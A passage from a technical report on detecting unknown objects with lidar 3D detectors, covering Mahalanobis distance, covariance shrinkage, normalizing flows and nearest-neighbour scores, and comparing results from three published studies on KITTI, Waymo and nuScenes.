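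Errors in the estimated variance matter most in the directions where the features vary least. By chance, the training vectors vary less in some directions than the class as a whole does. Inverting the covariance matrix then gives those directions too much weight, so new objects of the same class get large distances and look unusual.

To see the size of the effect, suppose an engineer fits a separate Gaussian to 2,381 bicycles, the number annotated in the nuScenes validation set, and that their vectors are independent and truly Gaussian. The average squared distance of the training bicycles from their own mean is exactly 512, whatever the data. For new bicycles, standard theory gives an average of about 653. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training bicycles would be roughly 560 and would reject almost every new one. This is another reason to set the threshold on held-out objects, which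 restores the intended false-alarm rate. The noise in the distances remains, however, and can hide unknown objects that differ only moderately from known ones.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, found the same problem in simulations with 2,000 channels. With 5,000 training vectors, an outlier needed a distance of more than 62 to stand out from new known samples. With 20,000, a distance of 50 was enough.

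A shared covariance helps because it is estimated from all the classes together. With all 204,528 known objects in the nuScenes validation set, the same theory predicts an excess of about 0.3% for new objects, instead of 28%. Pooling still needs enough data. In another simulation by Maciejewski and colleagues, two classes with 1,000 vectors each shared a 2,000-channel covariance, and the AUROC was close to 50%.

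Shrinkage is the other common remedy. Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, mix the estimate with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}{k}\,I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma / k$ is the average variance of the channels and $I$ is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the variances from 4 and 0.25 to about 3.81 and 0.44. The distance of (2, 0) hardly changes, but the distance of (0, 2) falls from 4 to about 3. Ledoit and Wolf's method sets $\alpha$ from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the matrix.

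The most accurate matrix is not necessarily the best one for finding unknown objects. Shrinkage reduces the influence of directions with little variance, which carried most of the useful information in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test. *ReMaD* (2026) goes further and discards the directions with the least variance, on the grounds that they mostly magnify noise. These views can both be right, because such directions may be informative only when there is plenty of data. It is therefore best to check the amount of shrinkage for a lidar detector on held-out data, ideally with some unknown objects that are not used in the final test.

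### One cluster per class

The Gaussian model assumes that each class forms a single cluster around its mean. Lidar features may not fit this assumption, because the vector also has to encode a car's heading, and cars on a street mostly point along it or across it. Suppose one channel is close to 3 for cars along the street and close to −3 for cars across it, with a variance of 0.25 within each group. A single Gaussian fitted to both groups has a mean of 0 and a variance of 9.25. An unknown object with a value of 0, which no car has, would then get a distance of 0, while ordinary cars get a distance of about 1, so the object would look more familiar than any car. Differences in range could split a class in the same way.

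*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested the Gaussian assumption on image classifiers. If the features of a class were Gaussian, its feature vectors would have similar lengths in a space of about a thousand dimensions. In the SwinV2 network, the lengths varied widely within and between classes, with many extreme values. The covariance also differed between classes. A measure of this difference, which is zero when all classes have the same covariance, was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for a version of the ViT network.

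The Mahalanobis score performed much worse with SwinV2 than with the ViT (an FPR-95 of 58.2% against 31.3% on a set of unfamiliar images), even though SwinV2 was the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). A lidar detector's accuracy is probably an equally poor indicator of whether its features suit this score.

Müller and Hein also found that short vectors got low novelty scores whether or not the input was familiar. They propose first scaling every vector to the same length. Before adopting a length correction, an engineer can plot the lengths of a lidar detector's vectors by class, which requires no unknown objects.

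Testing each channel separately is less informative, because channels that each look Gaussian may still have a joint distribution that isn't Gaussian. Such a test can still detect cases like the car example above. *Igeood* (2022) applied a standard normality test to single channels of an image classifier and found them close to Gaussian in most layers, but sometimes not in the last block.

### Activations that cannot be negative

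As Lang and colleagues describe, the final feature maps of PointPillars also pass through a ReLU, so they contain no negative values and no channel can be exactly Gaussian. *Classifying high-dimensional Gaussian mixtures* (2021) shows that applying a ReLU to a Gaussian moves all the probability below zero to zero and leaves the positive part unchanged.

If a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before the ReLU, the ReLU sets half of its values to zero, which changes the mean to 0.40 and the standard deviation to 0.58. A Gaussian with this mean and standard deviation puts about a quarter of its probability below zero, where the channel has no values after the ReLU.

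Channels that are usually zero cause more trouble. If the mean before the ReLU is −2, about 98% of known objects are at zero afterwards, and the standard deviation is only 0.076. A value of 1 is then 13 standard deviations from the mean. If the channel is uncorrelated with the others, this value alone adds about 170 to a squared distance that averages 384 for known objects. Such a value can indicate an unknown object, but about one known object in 740 also has a value of 1 or more in this channel. With a hundred independent channels like it, about one known object in eight would have at least one such value.

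If a channel is zero for every known object, its variance is zero and the covariance matrix has no inverse, however large the training set is. Shrinkage fixes this by giving the channel a small variance. Deleting the channel also works, but it discards what could be a clear sign of an unknown object, since any activation in that channel would be new.

A power transformation, such as taking square roots, can reduce the skew by pulling in the large values. *Free Lunch for Few-shot Learning* (2021) applies one to image features to make them more Gaussian. Taking square roots leaves zeros unchanged, however, so the spike remains.

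### The same object many times

Standard estimates of covariance error, including the ones above, assume that the vectors are independent. Lidar training sets violate this assumption because one car can supply several vectors in a single frame and also appears in successive frames.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Waymo Open Dataset's 6.1 million vehicle boxes belong to about 60,000 tracked vehicles, and its 67,000 cyclist boxes to only 620 tracked cyclists. Each object therefore appears about a hundred times on average. Range and angle change as the car drives past, but a cyclist's build and bicycle stay the same.

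The sample contains as much information as between 620 and 67,000 independent vectors. At the lower end, a separate 512-channel covariance for cyclists would be nearly useless, because the calculation used for the bicycles would give new cyclists an average squared distance almost six times that of the training cyclists. Ledoit and Wolf's formula would also shrink the covariance too little, because it counts repeated vectors as independent.

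A shared covariance matrix is an average of the class covariances, weighted by the number of vectors in each class, so repetition also affects how much each class contributes to it. If each car supplies nine vectors and each pedestrian one, cars get 90% of the weight on a street with equal numbers of both. The score then measures a pedestrian's distance from the pedestrian mean relative to a spread that comes largely from cars. Taking one vector per object in each frame would remove the extra weight cars get from their size. Weighting each tracked object equally would also stop a parked car that stays in view from counting more than a cyclist who passes quickly.

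If frames from one drive end up in both the training and the held-out set, the same parked cars appear in both, and the threshold will be too low for new streets. Splitting the data by drive avoids this.

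## Normalizing flows and other density scores

A density model estimates how common each feature vector is among known objects. A flexible one can follow several clusters within a class, unlike the single Gaussian behind the Mahalanobis score. In the earlier example, one channel is close to 3 for cars along the street and −3 for cars across it, with a variance of 0.25 in each group. If the groups are equally large, the density is

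$$p(f) = \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(f;\,3,\,0.25) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal N(f;\,-3,\,0.25)$$

The negative logarithm of this density can serve as a novelty score:

| Value of the channel | Squared Mahalanobis distance (one Gaussian) | Negative log-density (two clusters) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (typical car) | 0.97 | 0.9 |
| 4 (car at the edge of its cluster) | 1.73 | 2.9 |
| 0 (the mean of all cars) | 0 | 18.2 |
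| 10 (far from all cars) | 10.8 | 98.9 |

At 0, where the Mahalanobis distance is lowest, the density is about 33 million times lower than at 3.

In this example, an engineer could fit two Gaussians. With 512 channels, nobody knows the number or shape of the clusters in advance, but a normalizing flow can learn both from the data.

### The change-of-variables formula

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network $g$ that turns a feature vector $f$ into a vector $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts $g$ until the vectors of known objects follow a simple base distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every channel. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*, compute the density of an input with the standard change-of-variables formula, whose logarithm is

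$$\log p(f) = \log p_Z\big(g(f)\big) + \log\left|\det J_g(f)\right|$$

Here $p_Z$ is the base density and $J_g$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $z$ with respect to $f$. Its determinant measures how much $g$ stretches the space around $f$. For only the cars along the street, $g(f) = 2(f-3)$ maps the feature values to a standard Gaussian. At $f=3$ the base density is 0.399, and multiplying it by the stretching factor of 2 gives 0.798, the correct peak density for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5.

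With a standard Gaussian base and $k$ channels, the novelty score is

$$S(f) = -\log p(f) = \tfrac12\lVert g(f)\rVert^2 - \log\left|\det J_g(f)\right| + \tfrac{k}{2}\log 2\pi$$

If $g$ is linear, the stretching is the same everywhere and $\lVert g(f)\rVert^2$ is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so a single Gaussian is the simplest case of a flow. Training minimises the average of $S$ over known objects and requires no unknown objects.

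### One RealNVP coupling layer

The flows in the lidar studies use RealNVP, a design by Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio that stacks many simple invertible layers. One coupling layer works as follows:

1. Split the vector into two halves, $f_a$ and $f_b$.
2. Feed $f_a$ to a small network that returns a log-scale $s$ and a shift $t$ for every number in $f_b$.
3. Copy the first half, then scale and shift the second:
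$$z_a = f_a, \qquad z_b = f_b \odot e^{s(f_a)} + t(f_a)$$
4. To invert the layer, compute $s$ and $t$ again from the unchanged first half and undo the two operations:
$$f_a = z_a, \qquad f_b = \big(z_b - t(z_a)\big)\odot e^{-s(z_a)}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Inverting the flow doesn't require inverting the small network, so the network can be as complicated as the data require. The determinant is also easy to compute, because its logarithm is the sum of the entries of $s(f_a)$.

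Suppose the vector is (1, 5) and the network takes the first half, 1, and returns $s = \log 2$ and $t = -9$. The second number becomes $5\times 2 - 9 = 1$, so $z = (1, 1)$. The inverse recovers the original 5 as $(1+9)/2$. If this were the only layer, the novelty score would be $1 - 0.69 + 1.84 = 2.14$.

A single layer leaves half of the vector unchanged, so the next layer swaps the roles of the halves. The log-determinants of all layers add up to the log-determinant of the whole flow.

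### The flows used on lidar features

| Study | Detector | Features | Driving data | Coupling layers | Hidden width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | PointPillars | Final backbone output | KITTI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Kösel and colleagues | CenterPoint | Neck map | nuScenes | 32 | 1,024 |
| Piroli and colleagues | PV-RCNN++ | Output of the grid step | KITTI and Waymo | 32 | 1,024 |

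The hidden width is the number of units in the inner layers of the networks that compute $s$ and $t$. Huang and colleagues trained their flow for 2,320 steps with a batch size of 8. If that means eight frames per batch, they made exactly five passes over their 3,712 training frames. Kösel and colleagues present their flow as a replication of Huang's method, but the papers don't show whether the two flows are the same size.

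A flow with 32 layers of width 1,024 has about 25 million weights on a 512-channel vector, assuming one network with a single hidden layer computes both $s$ and $t$. By comparison, the whole CenterPoint detector has about 30 million, according to Soum-Fontez and colleagues, and a shared covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

Training maximizes only the density that a flow assigns to known objects. Two flows with different random starting weights can therefore fit those objects equally well but assign different densities to the regions between and around them, where unknown objects may fall. This could be one reason why results varied widely between Kösel and colleagues' five seeds. The Mahalanobis score has no such randomness once the detector and the training vectors are fixed. Averaging the scores of several flows should reduce the variation, but it multiplies the computation.

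### Separated clusters

A flow can stretch and bend space but cannot tear it. The standard Gaussian is one connected cloud, so a flow that starts from it leaves thin bridges of density between clusters that should be separate. Feng and colleagues call these bridges "filaments".

Coupling layers cannot avoid this. Suppose two channels both depend on a car's heading. A layer can use the heading information in the first channel to shift the second, so that cars facing along the street and cars facing across it overlap in the second channel. The first channel still has two clusters, but the second no longer contains the heading information that a later layer would need to merge them.

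In the one-dimensional example, only about 2% of the cars lie between −2 and 2. The flow has to squeeze this four-unit gap into about 0.06 units of the base distribution, and its slope at the centre should be about 3 in 100 million. If the slope never drops below 0.01, the density at 0 is about 0.004, which gives a novelty score of 5.5 instead of 18.2. A real car three standard deviations from the centre of its cluster scores 5.4, so the unknown object would hardly stand out from unusual cars. Feng and colleagues add that such extreme slopes make training unstable and the computed likelihoods unreliable.

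More layers help only partly and cost more computation. Feng and colleagues instead use a base distribution that can have gaps of its own. They draw $z$ from a standard Gaussian $\pi$ and keep it with a learned probability $a(z\mid y)$, which depends on the class $y$. After $T-1$ rejections, they keep the next draw regardless. The base density is then

$$p(z\mid y) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a(z\mid y)\,\pi(z)}{Z_y} + \alpha\,\pi(z), \qquad \alpha = (1-Z_y)^{T-1}$$

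where $Z_y$ is the average acceptance probability. With $Z_y = 0.5$ and $T = 10$, $\alpha$ is about 0.002. Where $a$ is zero, the base density is therefore only about a five-hundredth of the Gaussian's, and the flow no longer needs to create the whole gap by squeezing.

The method was tested on Faster R-CNN, a camera detector, with some classes of the Pascal VOC image collection held out as unknown. It raised the AUROC from 91.5% with a single Gaussian base to 94.6%. The new base with the ordinary likelihood objective reached only 91.9%. The rest of the gain came with an objective that also trains $z$ to predict the class. On COCO, another image collection, the full method improved the AUROC by just one point, to 93.4%.

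The input to these flows is the detector's logits, which are far fewer than the hundreds of channels in the lidar studies. None of the lidar studies examined here tested such a base distribution. It seems worth trying because lidar features may cluster by heading as well as by class, but the camera results are weak evidence of how much it would help.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection*, score individual lidar points instead of boxes, with a method that might reduce the problem in another way. A network reconstructs each point's features from six learned prototypes of normal features, and the score starts from the Mahalanobis distance of the reconstruction error. If the reconstruction captures most of the differences between clusters, the errors may form a single cluster that a Gaussian fits better. Jiang and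 colleagues instead justify this distance on the grounds that the size of the error alone ignores how its channels vary together.

### High likelihood is not typicality

Even a perfectly fitted density can be misleading in many dimensions. A standard Gaussian with 512 channels has its highest density at $z = 0$, but known objects are practically never near that point. Each channel is often close to zero, but all 512 almost never are at once. The squared length of $z$ averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32.

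If the log-determinant is zero, known objects have an average novelty score of about 726, with a standard deviation of 16. An object at $z = 0$ scores about 470, so the flow ranks it as more familiar than any real car, even though its score is 16 standard deviations below the average. The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem.

A typicality score flags unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. A simple version is $|S(f) - \bar S|$, where $\bar S$ is the average score of held-out known objects. Feng and colleagues cite Nalisnick and colleagues, who use typicality to find unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues use the plain log-likelihood.

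It is unclear how often unknown lidar objects land too close to the centre, but it could happen if they activate the detector's channels only weakly. In *ALOOD*, Kösel and colleagues found that multiplying their similarity scores by the length of the feature vector separated known and unknown objects better, because the unknown ones tended to have shorter vectors. But those vectors came from extra trained layers, so the finding may not apply to the detector's own features. Plotting the flow scores of known and unknown test objects together would show whether some unknown objects score unusually low.

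The ranking also depends on the choice of coordinates for the features. Suppose two objects have values of 1 and 100 in one channel and equal density. After a square-root transformation, the density at the second value is ten times that at the first. A power transformation that makes features look more Gaussian can therefore change which objects a flow flags.

Piroli and colleagues raise a more basic objection to all density scores. They argue that a detector often mislabels an unknown object because the object's features resemble those of a known one. Even an accurate density model cannot separate two objects with the same feature vector.

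### One-class SVMs and nearest neighbours

Huang and colleagues train a one-class SVM (support vector machine) for each class and keep the highest of the three outputs, so an object counts as familiar if it fits any class. They set $\nu = 0.01$, which allows roughly 1% of the training vectors to fall outside the boundary, and $\gamma = 2.0$, which determines how quickly the similarity of two vectors falls with distance. In the usual Gaussian kernel, the similarity is $e^{-\gamma\lVert f-f'\rVert^2}$, which is 0.14 at a distance of 1 and 0.0003 at a distance of 2. If 256 independent channels each have a variance of 0.1, the squared distance between two cars averages about 51, so even two cars have a similarity of practically zero. This may be why the method did so poorly, but the explanation is uncertain because Huang and colleagues don't report how they scaled the features.

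Nearest-neighbour scores measure how far a new vector is from the stored training vectors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) scales all vectors to unit length and uses the distance $r_q$ to the $q$-th nearest one as the score. With $N$ stored vectors, the implied density is proportional to $q/(N r_q^{\,k-1})$, so a large distance means a low density whatever the shape of the clusters. On an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, this score had an average FPR-95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, but the Mahalanobis distance was much better on photographs of house numbers (9.2% against 28.0%). In the same paper, the one-class SVM had an AUROC of 65.2%, against 97.9% for nearest neighbours on the same features.

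None of the lidar detector studies examined for this report tested a nearest-neighbour score. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes the most similar method, a detector by Cen and colleagues that adds up an object's distances to the learned prototypes of all classes. Training pulls known objects towards their own class's prototype, while unknown objects stay near the centre, so a small sum indicates an unknown object.

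*3DOS* (Alliegro, Cappio Borlino and Tommasi, 2022) also provides indirect evidence from classifiers of single 3D objects. It compared a flow of eight coupling blocks with a score based on ordinary distances between features, using point clouds sampled from computer models. With one classifier, the two scores had nearly the same average AUROC (88.5% for the flow and 89.1% for the distance score), but with another, the distance score did better (88.6% against 81.2%). Those point clouds cover the whole surface of each object evenly, unlike lidar scans, so the result is only a reason to run the same comparison on a lidar detector.

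Such a test would need little memory or computation. Storing 204,528 vectors of 512 numbers takes about 420 megabytes. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the vectors and reduced $q$ from 1,000 to 10, and FPR-95 worsened by less than one percentage point.

The choice of $q$ needs care with driving data, because one parked car can supply a hundred nearly identical vectors. With $q = 50$, the nearest neighbours of another view of that car would all come from the same car, so the view would get a very low score even if no other car resembled it. Keeping only a few vectors per tracked object would prevent this. Scaling the vectors to unit length also needs testing, since it was essential in Sun's image experiments but removes the differences in length that helped in *ALOOD*.

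## What the scores achieved on three detectors

Three studies have tested density scores on the boxes of a lidar detector, with different results. The normalizing flow did best on PointPillars in 2022, roughly matched the detector's confidence on PV-RCNN++ in 2023 and ranked last on CenterPoint in 2024. The first two studies also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which had a lower AUROC in both than either the flow or a simple score from the detector's output.

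### PointPillars with pasted objects (2022)

Huang and colleagues needed unknown objects that PointPillars would put a box on. They considered holding back some labelled classes, but lidar datasets such as KITTI label only a handful, and the detector might have missed the held-back objects anyway. They instead collected objects from four sources and pasted them into KITTI scenes:

- simulated objects from CARLA, a driving simulator
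- "ignored" objects from KITTI itself
- KITTI background objects that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, sorted by hand into potted plants, bike racks, low traffic signs, sidewalk signs and thin signs
- unusual vehicles from Waymo, including motorcycles, scooters, diggers and excavators

The program picks an object and a scene at random and adds the object's points to the scene. It places the object in a new, random direction from the sensor but at its original range, so that the spacing of the points stays realistic. It accepts the result only if the object overlaps no existing object, the detector gives it a box with a confidence above 0.3, and the detections of the original objects stay the same.

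The confidence rule makes the test somewhat harder for the softmax maximum, because it removes the unknown objects with the lowest confidence. It also makes each test scene specific to one detector, although Huang and colleagues report that the same objects consistently fooled several models.

The researchers generated the test scenes, trained the models and ran the evaluation three times, then averaged the results. They also resampled the detections to balance known and unknown objects.

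| Source of the unknown objects | AUROC: softmax | AUROC: Mahalanobis | AUROC: flow | FPR-95: softmax | FPR-95: Mahalanobis | FPR-95: flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.0% | 83.8% | 90.3% | 33.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| CARLA | 96.0% | 88.3% | 93.6% | 10.4% | 37.5% | 19.9% |
| KITTI, ignored | 95.6% | 86.3% | 85.8% | 21.2% | 54.4% | 31.2% |
| KITTI, mistaken for pedestrians | 82.8% | 72.5% | 91.7% | 36.4% | 59.5% | 16.3% |
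| Waymo vehicles | 83.2% | 88.3% | 85.4% | 52.2% | 43.5% | 33.0% |

The flow's overall lead in AUROC is only 0.3 points, less than its standard deviation of 0.5 over the three repetitions. The lead also depends on the mix of objects: if each source had the same weight, the softmax maximum would lead, 89.4% to 89.1%. The flow's advantage on FPR-95 is more robust and would still be about five points with equal weights.

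Objects mistaken for pedestrians are the closest match to the problem a novelty score should solve. On these objects, the flow had an AUROC 19 points higher than the Mahalanobis distance. Both scores used the final backbone output of PointPillars, so the features contained information that the flow could use and the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance could not. Several clusters within a class would produce such a gap, but nobody has checked whether pedestrian features form them.

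Huang and colleagues describe the Mahalanobis distance as relatively stable across the other sources. They link its drop on the mistaken objects to the detector's unusual combination of high softmax scores and high uncertainty estimates for those objects. This describes the objects but does not explain why their features should lie close to those of known objects.

On the Waymo vehicles, the Mahalanobis distance had the highest AUROC. The flow had a lower FPR-95, though, so it would detect more of these vehicles at a threshold that accepts 95% of the known objects. On the ignored objects, the Mahalanobis distance had an FPR-95 of 54.4%, but this is only a rough estimate because the standard deviation was 11 points.

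Huang and colleagues also estimated uncertainty by running the detector several times with random units switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The entropy of the resulting class probabilities had an AUROC of 83.5%, about the same as the Mahalanobis distance, but its FPR-95 was lower, at 39.6%. A measure of disagreement between the runs had an AUROC of only 60.5%. On the CARLA objects, its AUROC was 45.0%, which is worse than random guessing.

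No score was best on every source. Huang and colleagues suggest combining several scores but leave this to future work. The table gives some reason to expect a benefit, since the softmax maximum was about ten points ahead of the flow on the ignored objects and nine points behind on the mistaken ones.

### PV-RCNN++ and badly placed boxes (2023)

Piroli and colleagues wanted to find false detections, such as a bush labelled as a pedestrian. They compared every predicted box with the annotations, rather than pasting anything into the scenes, and called a box an outlier if the overlap was below 0.7 for vehicles or 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists.

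A box with the right size and heading for a car 1.6 metres wide, but placed 30 centimetres too far to one side, has an overlap of 0.68 with the car. It counts as an outlier, just like the box around the bush, and the published figures don't separate the two cases.

They used two datasets. KITTI has 3,769 validation scans, and the Waymo Open Dataset has about 40,000.

| Score | KITTI: AUROC | KITTI: FPR-95 | Waymo: AUROC | Waymo: FPR-95 |
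|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of PV-RCNN++ | 94.0% | 32.3% | 92.5% | 40.1% |
| Normalizing flow | 92.2% | 41.4% | 92.3% | 38.4% |

The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of at most 85.8% on KITTI and 86.1% on Waymo, at least six points below both scores in the table on each dataset. The gap was similar on PointPillars.

The detector's confidence has an advantage in this test, which separates outliers from other boxes by how well they overlap true objects. Shi and colleagues train PV-RCNN's confidence to predict this overlap, and PV-RCNN++ builds on their design. The flow isn't trained to predict overlap, so an AUROC within two points of the confidence's is fairly good. This result doesn't show whether the flow would also do well on new kinds of objects.

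Piroli and colleagues support their objection to density scores with a plot of the feature vectors made using t-SNE, a method for showing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. Many false detections appear close to the known objects in the plot.

The t-SNE plot is weak evidence that a density score must miss the outliers, because t-SNE can place two groups together even when a direction in the full feature space separates them. The paper's own trained method, which adds a small network to the detector and trains it on examples of false detections, reached an AUROC of 95.5% on KITTI. After that training, the features evidently contain more information about outliers than the flow found in the original features. But the method also continues to train the detector, so the original features may have been less informative.

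### CenterPoint and rare classes in nuScenes (2024)

Kösel and colleagues built the nuScenes OOD benchmark from real objects recorded on the road, leaving the point clouds unchanged. The known classes are the ten in the official nuScenes detection task, and the unknown ones are the nine rare categories that the task ignores. Almost three quarters of the unknown objects are "pushable-pullable" items, such as carts and bins.

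Known and unknown objects appear in the same scenes, whereas the usual tests of camera detectors treat every detection in one dataset as known and every detection in another as unknown. A score can do well on such a test by telling the two datasets apart.

Kösel and colleagues tested on the 150 validation scenes because the official test scenes lack the annotations they needed. Every method scored the same set of CenterPoint detections. They trained the flow with five random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

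| Score | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 88.9% | 44.6% | 13.7% |
| ODIN | 87.8% | 48.6% | 11.1% |
| Largest logit | 85.9% | 55.9% | 10.0% |
| CenterPoint's confidence | 85.1% | 63.0% | 7.9% |
| Energy | 82.2% | 73.8% | 5.3% |
| Normalizing flow | 67.0% ± 13.4 | 85.9% ± 8.0 | 3.0% ± 1.1 |

The version of ODIN used here divides all logits by 1,000 before computing the softmax maximum. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all class logits. Both take as little computation as the softmax maximum, but neither improved on it.

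The flow was last on every measure. Its five runs varied widely, with a mean of 67.0% and a standard deviation of 13.4 points, but at most one of them can have reached the softmax maximum's 88.9%. Two such runs would have made the standard deviation at least 18 points.

The neck map did contain useful information. Using the neck vector alone, the trained classifier of Kösel and colleagues reached an AUROC of 88.6%, with almost no variation between seeds. Training on rescaled known objects gave it an advantage, because many of the unknown objects in nuScenes are small. Even so, the result makes it unlikely that the unknown objects had the same vectors as the known ones.

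Kösel and colleagues did not investigate the flow's poor result. They also did not test the Mahalanobis distance, so there is no second density score to compare with the flow, and it remains unclear whether the features or this particular flow caused the poor result.

### The dispute over pasted objects

Kösel and colleagues built their benchmark because they distrusted pasted objects for two reasons. A pasted object doesn't leave the gap in the points behind it that a real object leaves by blocking the laser. The intensity of its points can also differ from the rest of the scene. A detector could respond to either difference, so its performance on pasted objects may not carry over to real ones.

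The missing gap can be large. Suppose a lidar is 1.8 metres above flat ground and an object 1.2 metres tall stands 10 metres away. The beam that just clears the object reaches the ground at 30 metres, so the object hides a 20-metre strip of ground. If the object is pasted, all the ground points in this strip remain. The final feature vector of PointPillars depends on a square extending almost 12 metres in each direction, so more than half of the strip can influence it.

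Huang and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Many lidar detectors, including theirs, train on scenes with extra cars and pedestrians copied from other scans, also without shadows behind them. Since these detectors have already seen objects without shadows, they considered it unnecessary to simulate shadows in the test. They adjusted the pasted points' intensity to match the overall distribution in KITTI.

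Their defence is reasonable for the detector's boxes and labels but less convincing for a novelty score based on features. Training teaches the detector to give a pasted car the right label, but the car's feature vector may still differ from that of a real car in ways that don't affect the label. The Mahalanobis distance is especially sensitive to such differences. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment with images, it depended mostly on feature directions that the classifier hardly used to separate the classes.

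A detail from the 2024 study supports this concern. Kösel and colleagues trained CenterPoint with the usual copied objects but trained their novelty classifier without this augmentation, because it made the results worse. If copied and original objects had equivalent features, the extra examples should have been harmless. The paper gives no figures for this effect, which could have other causes.

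The 2022 study's results by source are more favourable to pasting. The flow's largest lead over the softmax maximum was on the objects mistaken for pedestrians, which KITTI's own lidar had recorded. If the flow had mainly recognised foreign sensor data, it should have done best on the CARLA and Waymo objects. Mismatched intensity is unlikely to explain the lead, but missing shadows could, because every pasted object lacked one.

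The Mahalanobis distance fits the suspicion better, since its two best results were on the CARLA and Waymo objects. But it did almost as well on the ignored KITTI objects, so the pattern is not clear.

A control experiment could measure the effect by pasting in ordinary cars and pedestrians from other KITTI scans with the same procedure and computing their novelty scores. If the pasted cars scored higher than the cars already in the scene, part of the published AUROC would come from the pasting.

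Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, show how to make pasted objects more realistic. They insert computer models of household and other objects into real scans in four steps:

1. Rotate and scale the object, then place it on a flat surface such as the road.
2. Project the scene and the object into a range image, a grid with one cell for each direction that the lidar measures.
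3. Turn the grid back into points. This removes points that the object would hide and arranges the object's own points along the laser beams.
4. Calculate an intensity for each point on the object.

For the last step, they use the Lambertian model, which describes a matt surface:

$$i = \frac{\rho\,\max\big(0,\,-\langle \mathbf n,\mathbf r\rangle\big)}{d^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the material, $\mathbf n$ is the direction the surface faces, $\mathbf r$ is the direction of the laser beam and $d$ is the range. A surface facing the sensor has a quarter of the intensity at 40 metres as at 20 metres. Turning it by 60 degrees halves the intensity. Mosco and colleagues then scale the values to the average intensity of the scan and add a little random noise.

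CARLA calculates intensity from range alone, so at a given range a simulated sign would have the same intensity whether the beam hit it head-on or at a shallow angle. Matching the overall intensity distribution, as in the 2022 study, probably does not fix this. The Lambertian model is also limited, because real traffic signs often have reflective coatings that send much more light straight back to the sensor than a matt surface does.

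Mosco and colleagues score individual points instead of boxes, so their figures cannot be compared with those above. Their results show that a test with realistically pasted objects can rank methods differently from a test with real ones. On STU, a dataset with real unknown objects, their method reached an AUROC of 93.7%, compared with 86.7% for an ensemble of networks. On nuScenes scans with one pasted object, the ensemble scored higher, at 91.8% against 89.3%. The lidar also differed, with 128 beams in STU and 32 in nuScenes, so pasting may not be the cause of the reversal.

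Testing on real objects also has a practical drawback, because the mix of objects in a benchmark of recorded scenes depends on what happened to be on the road. Huang and colleagues could choose objects that the detector was certain to find and compare different kinds in similar numbers. The best evidence would come from running both kinds of test on the same detector, with the control for pasting.

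### Why the flow came first and then last

| | Huang and colleagues | Piroli and colleagues | Kösel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | PointPillars | PV-RCNN++ | CenterPoint |
| Driving data | KITTI | KITTI and Waymo | nuScenes |
| Known classes | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Treated as unknown | Pasted objects | Boxes with too little overlap | Nine rare categories |
| AUROC of the flow | 90.3% | 92.2% and 92.3% | 67.0% |
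| AUROC of the simple baseline | 90.0% (softmax) | 94.0% and 92.5% (confidence) | 88.9% (softmax) |

The flow's AUROC was 23 points lower in the last column than in the first, while the softmax maximum's was almost the same. This is evidence against the explanation that the unknown objects were harder in the last column's study, since harder objects would probably have lowered both AUROCs.

The number of known classes, ten in nuScenes and three in KITTI, may have affected the scores. Traffic cones and barriers, for example, are known classes in nuScenes, but KITTI detectors treat them as background. With more classes, known objects cover more of the feature space, so an unknown object is more likely to land near some of them. The flow also has more clusters to fit and more gaps between them where it must assign low density. But the number of classes would explain a lower average better than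 it would explain such large differences between seeds.

The size of the flow is unlikely to be the cause, because Piroli and colleagues used a flow as large as the one Kösel and colleagues used, and it reached more than 92%. However, Piroli's flow was trained on vectors from a different detector, and a size that suits one set of vectors may not suit another.

The variation between runs suggests a problem in training. On PointPillars, the standard deviation of the flow's AUROC was 0.5 points, even though each repetition used new test scenes and newly trained models. On CenterPoint, it was 13.4 points, even though the detector was fixed and only the seed changed. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the spread, but that imprecision is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

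One possible cause is channels that are almost always zero. A flow can raise the likelihood of the training vectors by continually stretching such a channel, because a value of exactly zero stays in place while the log-determinant grows. A new object with a small positive value in that channel then gets a very large novelty score, whether the object is known or unknown. How far each channel is stretched depends on the seed and the length of training. This is a guess, but it is easy to check by counting the channels that are nearly constant over the training objects. Adding a little noise to the vectors during training would limit the stretching.

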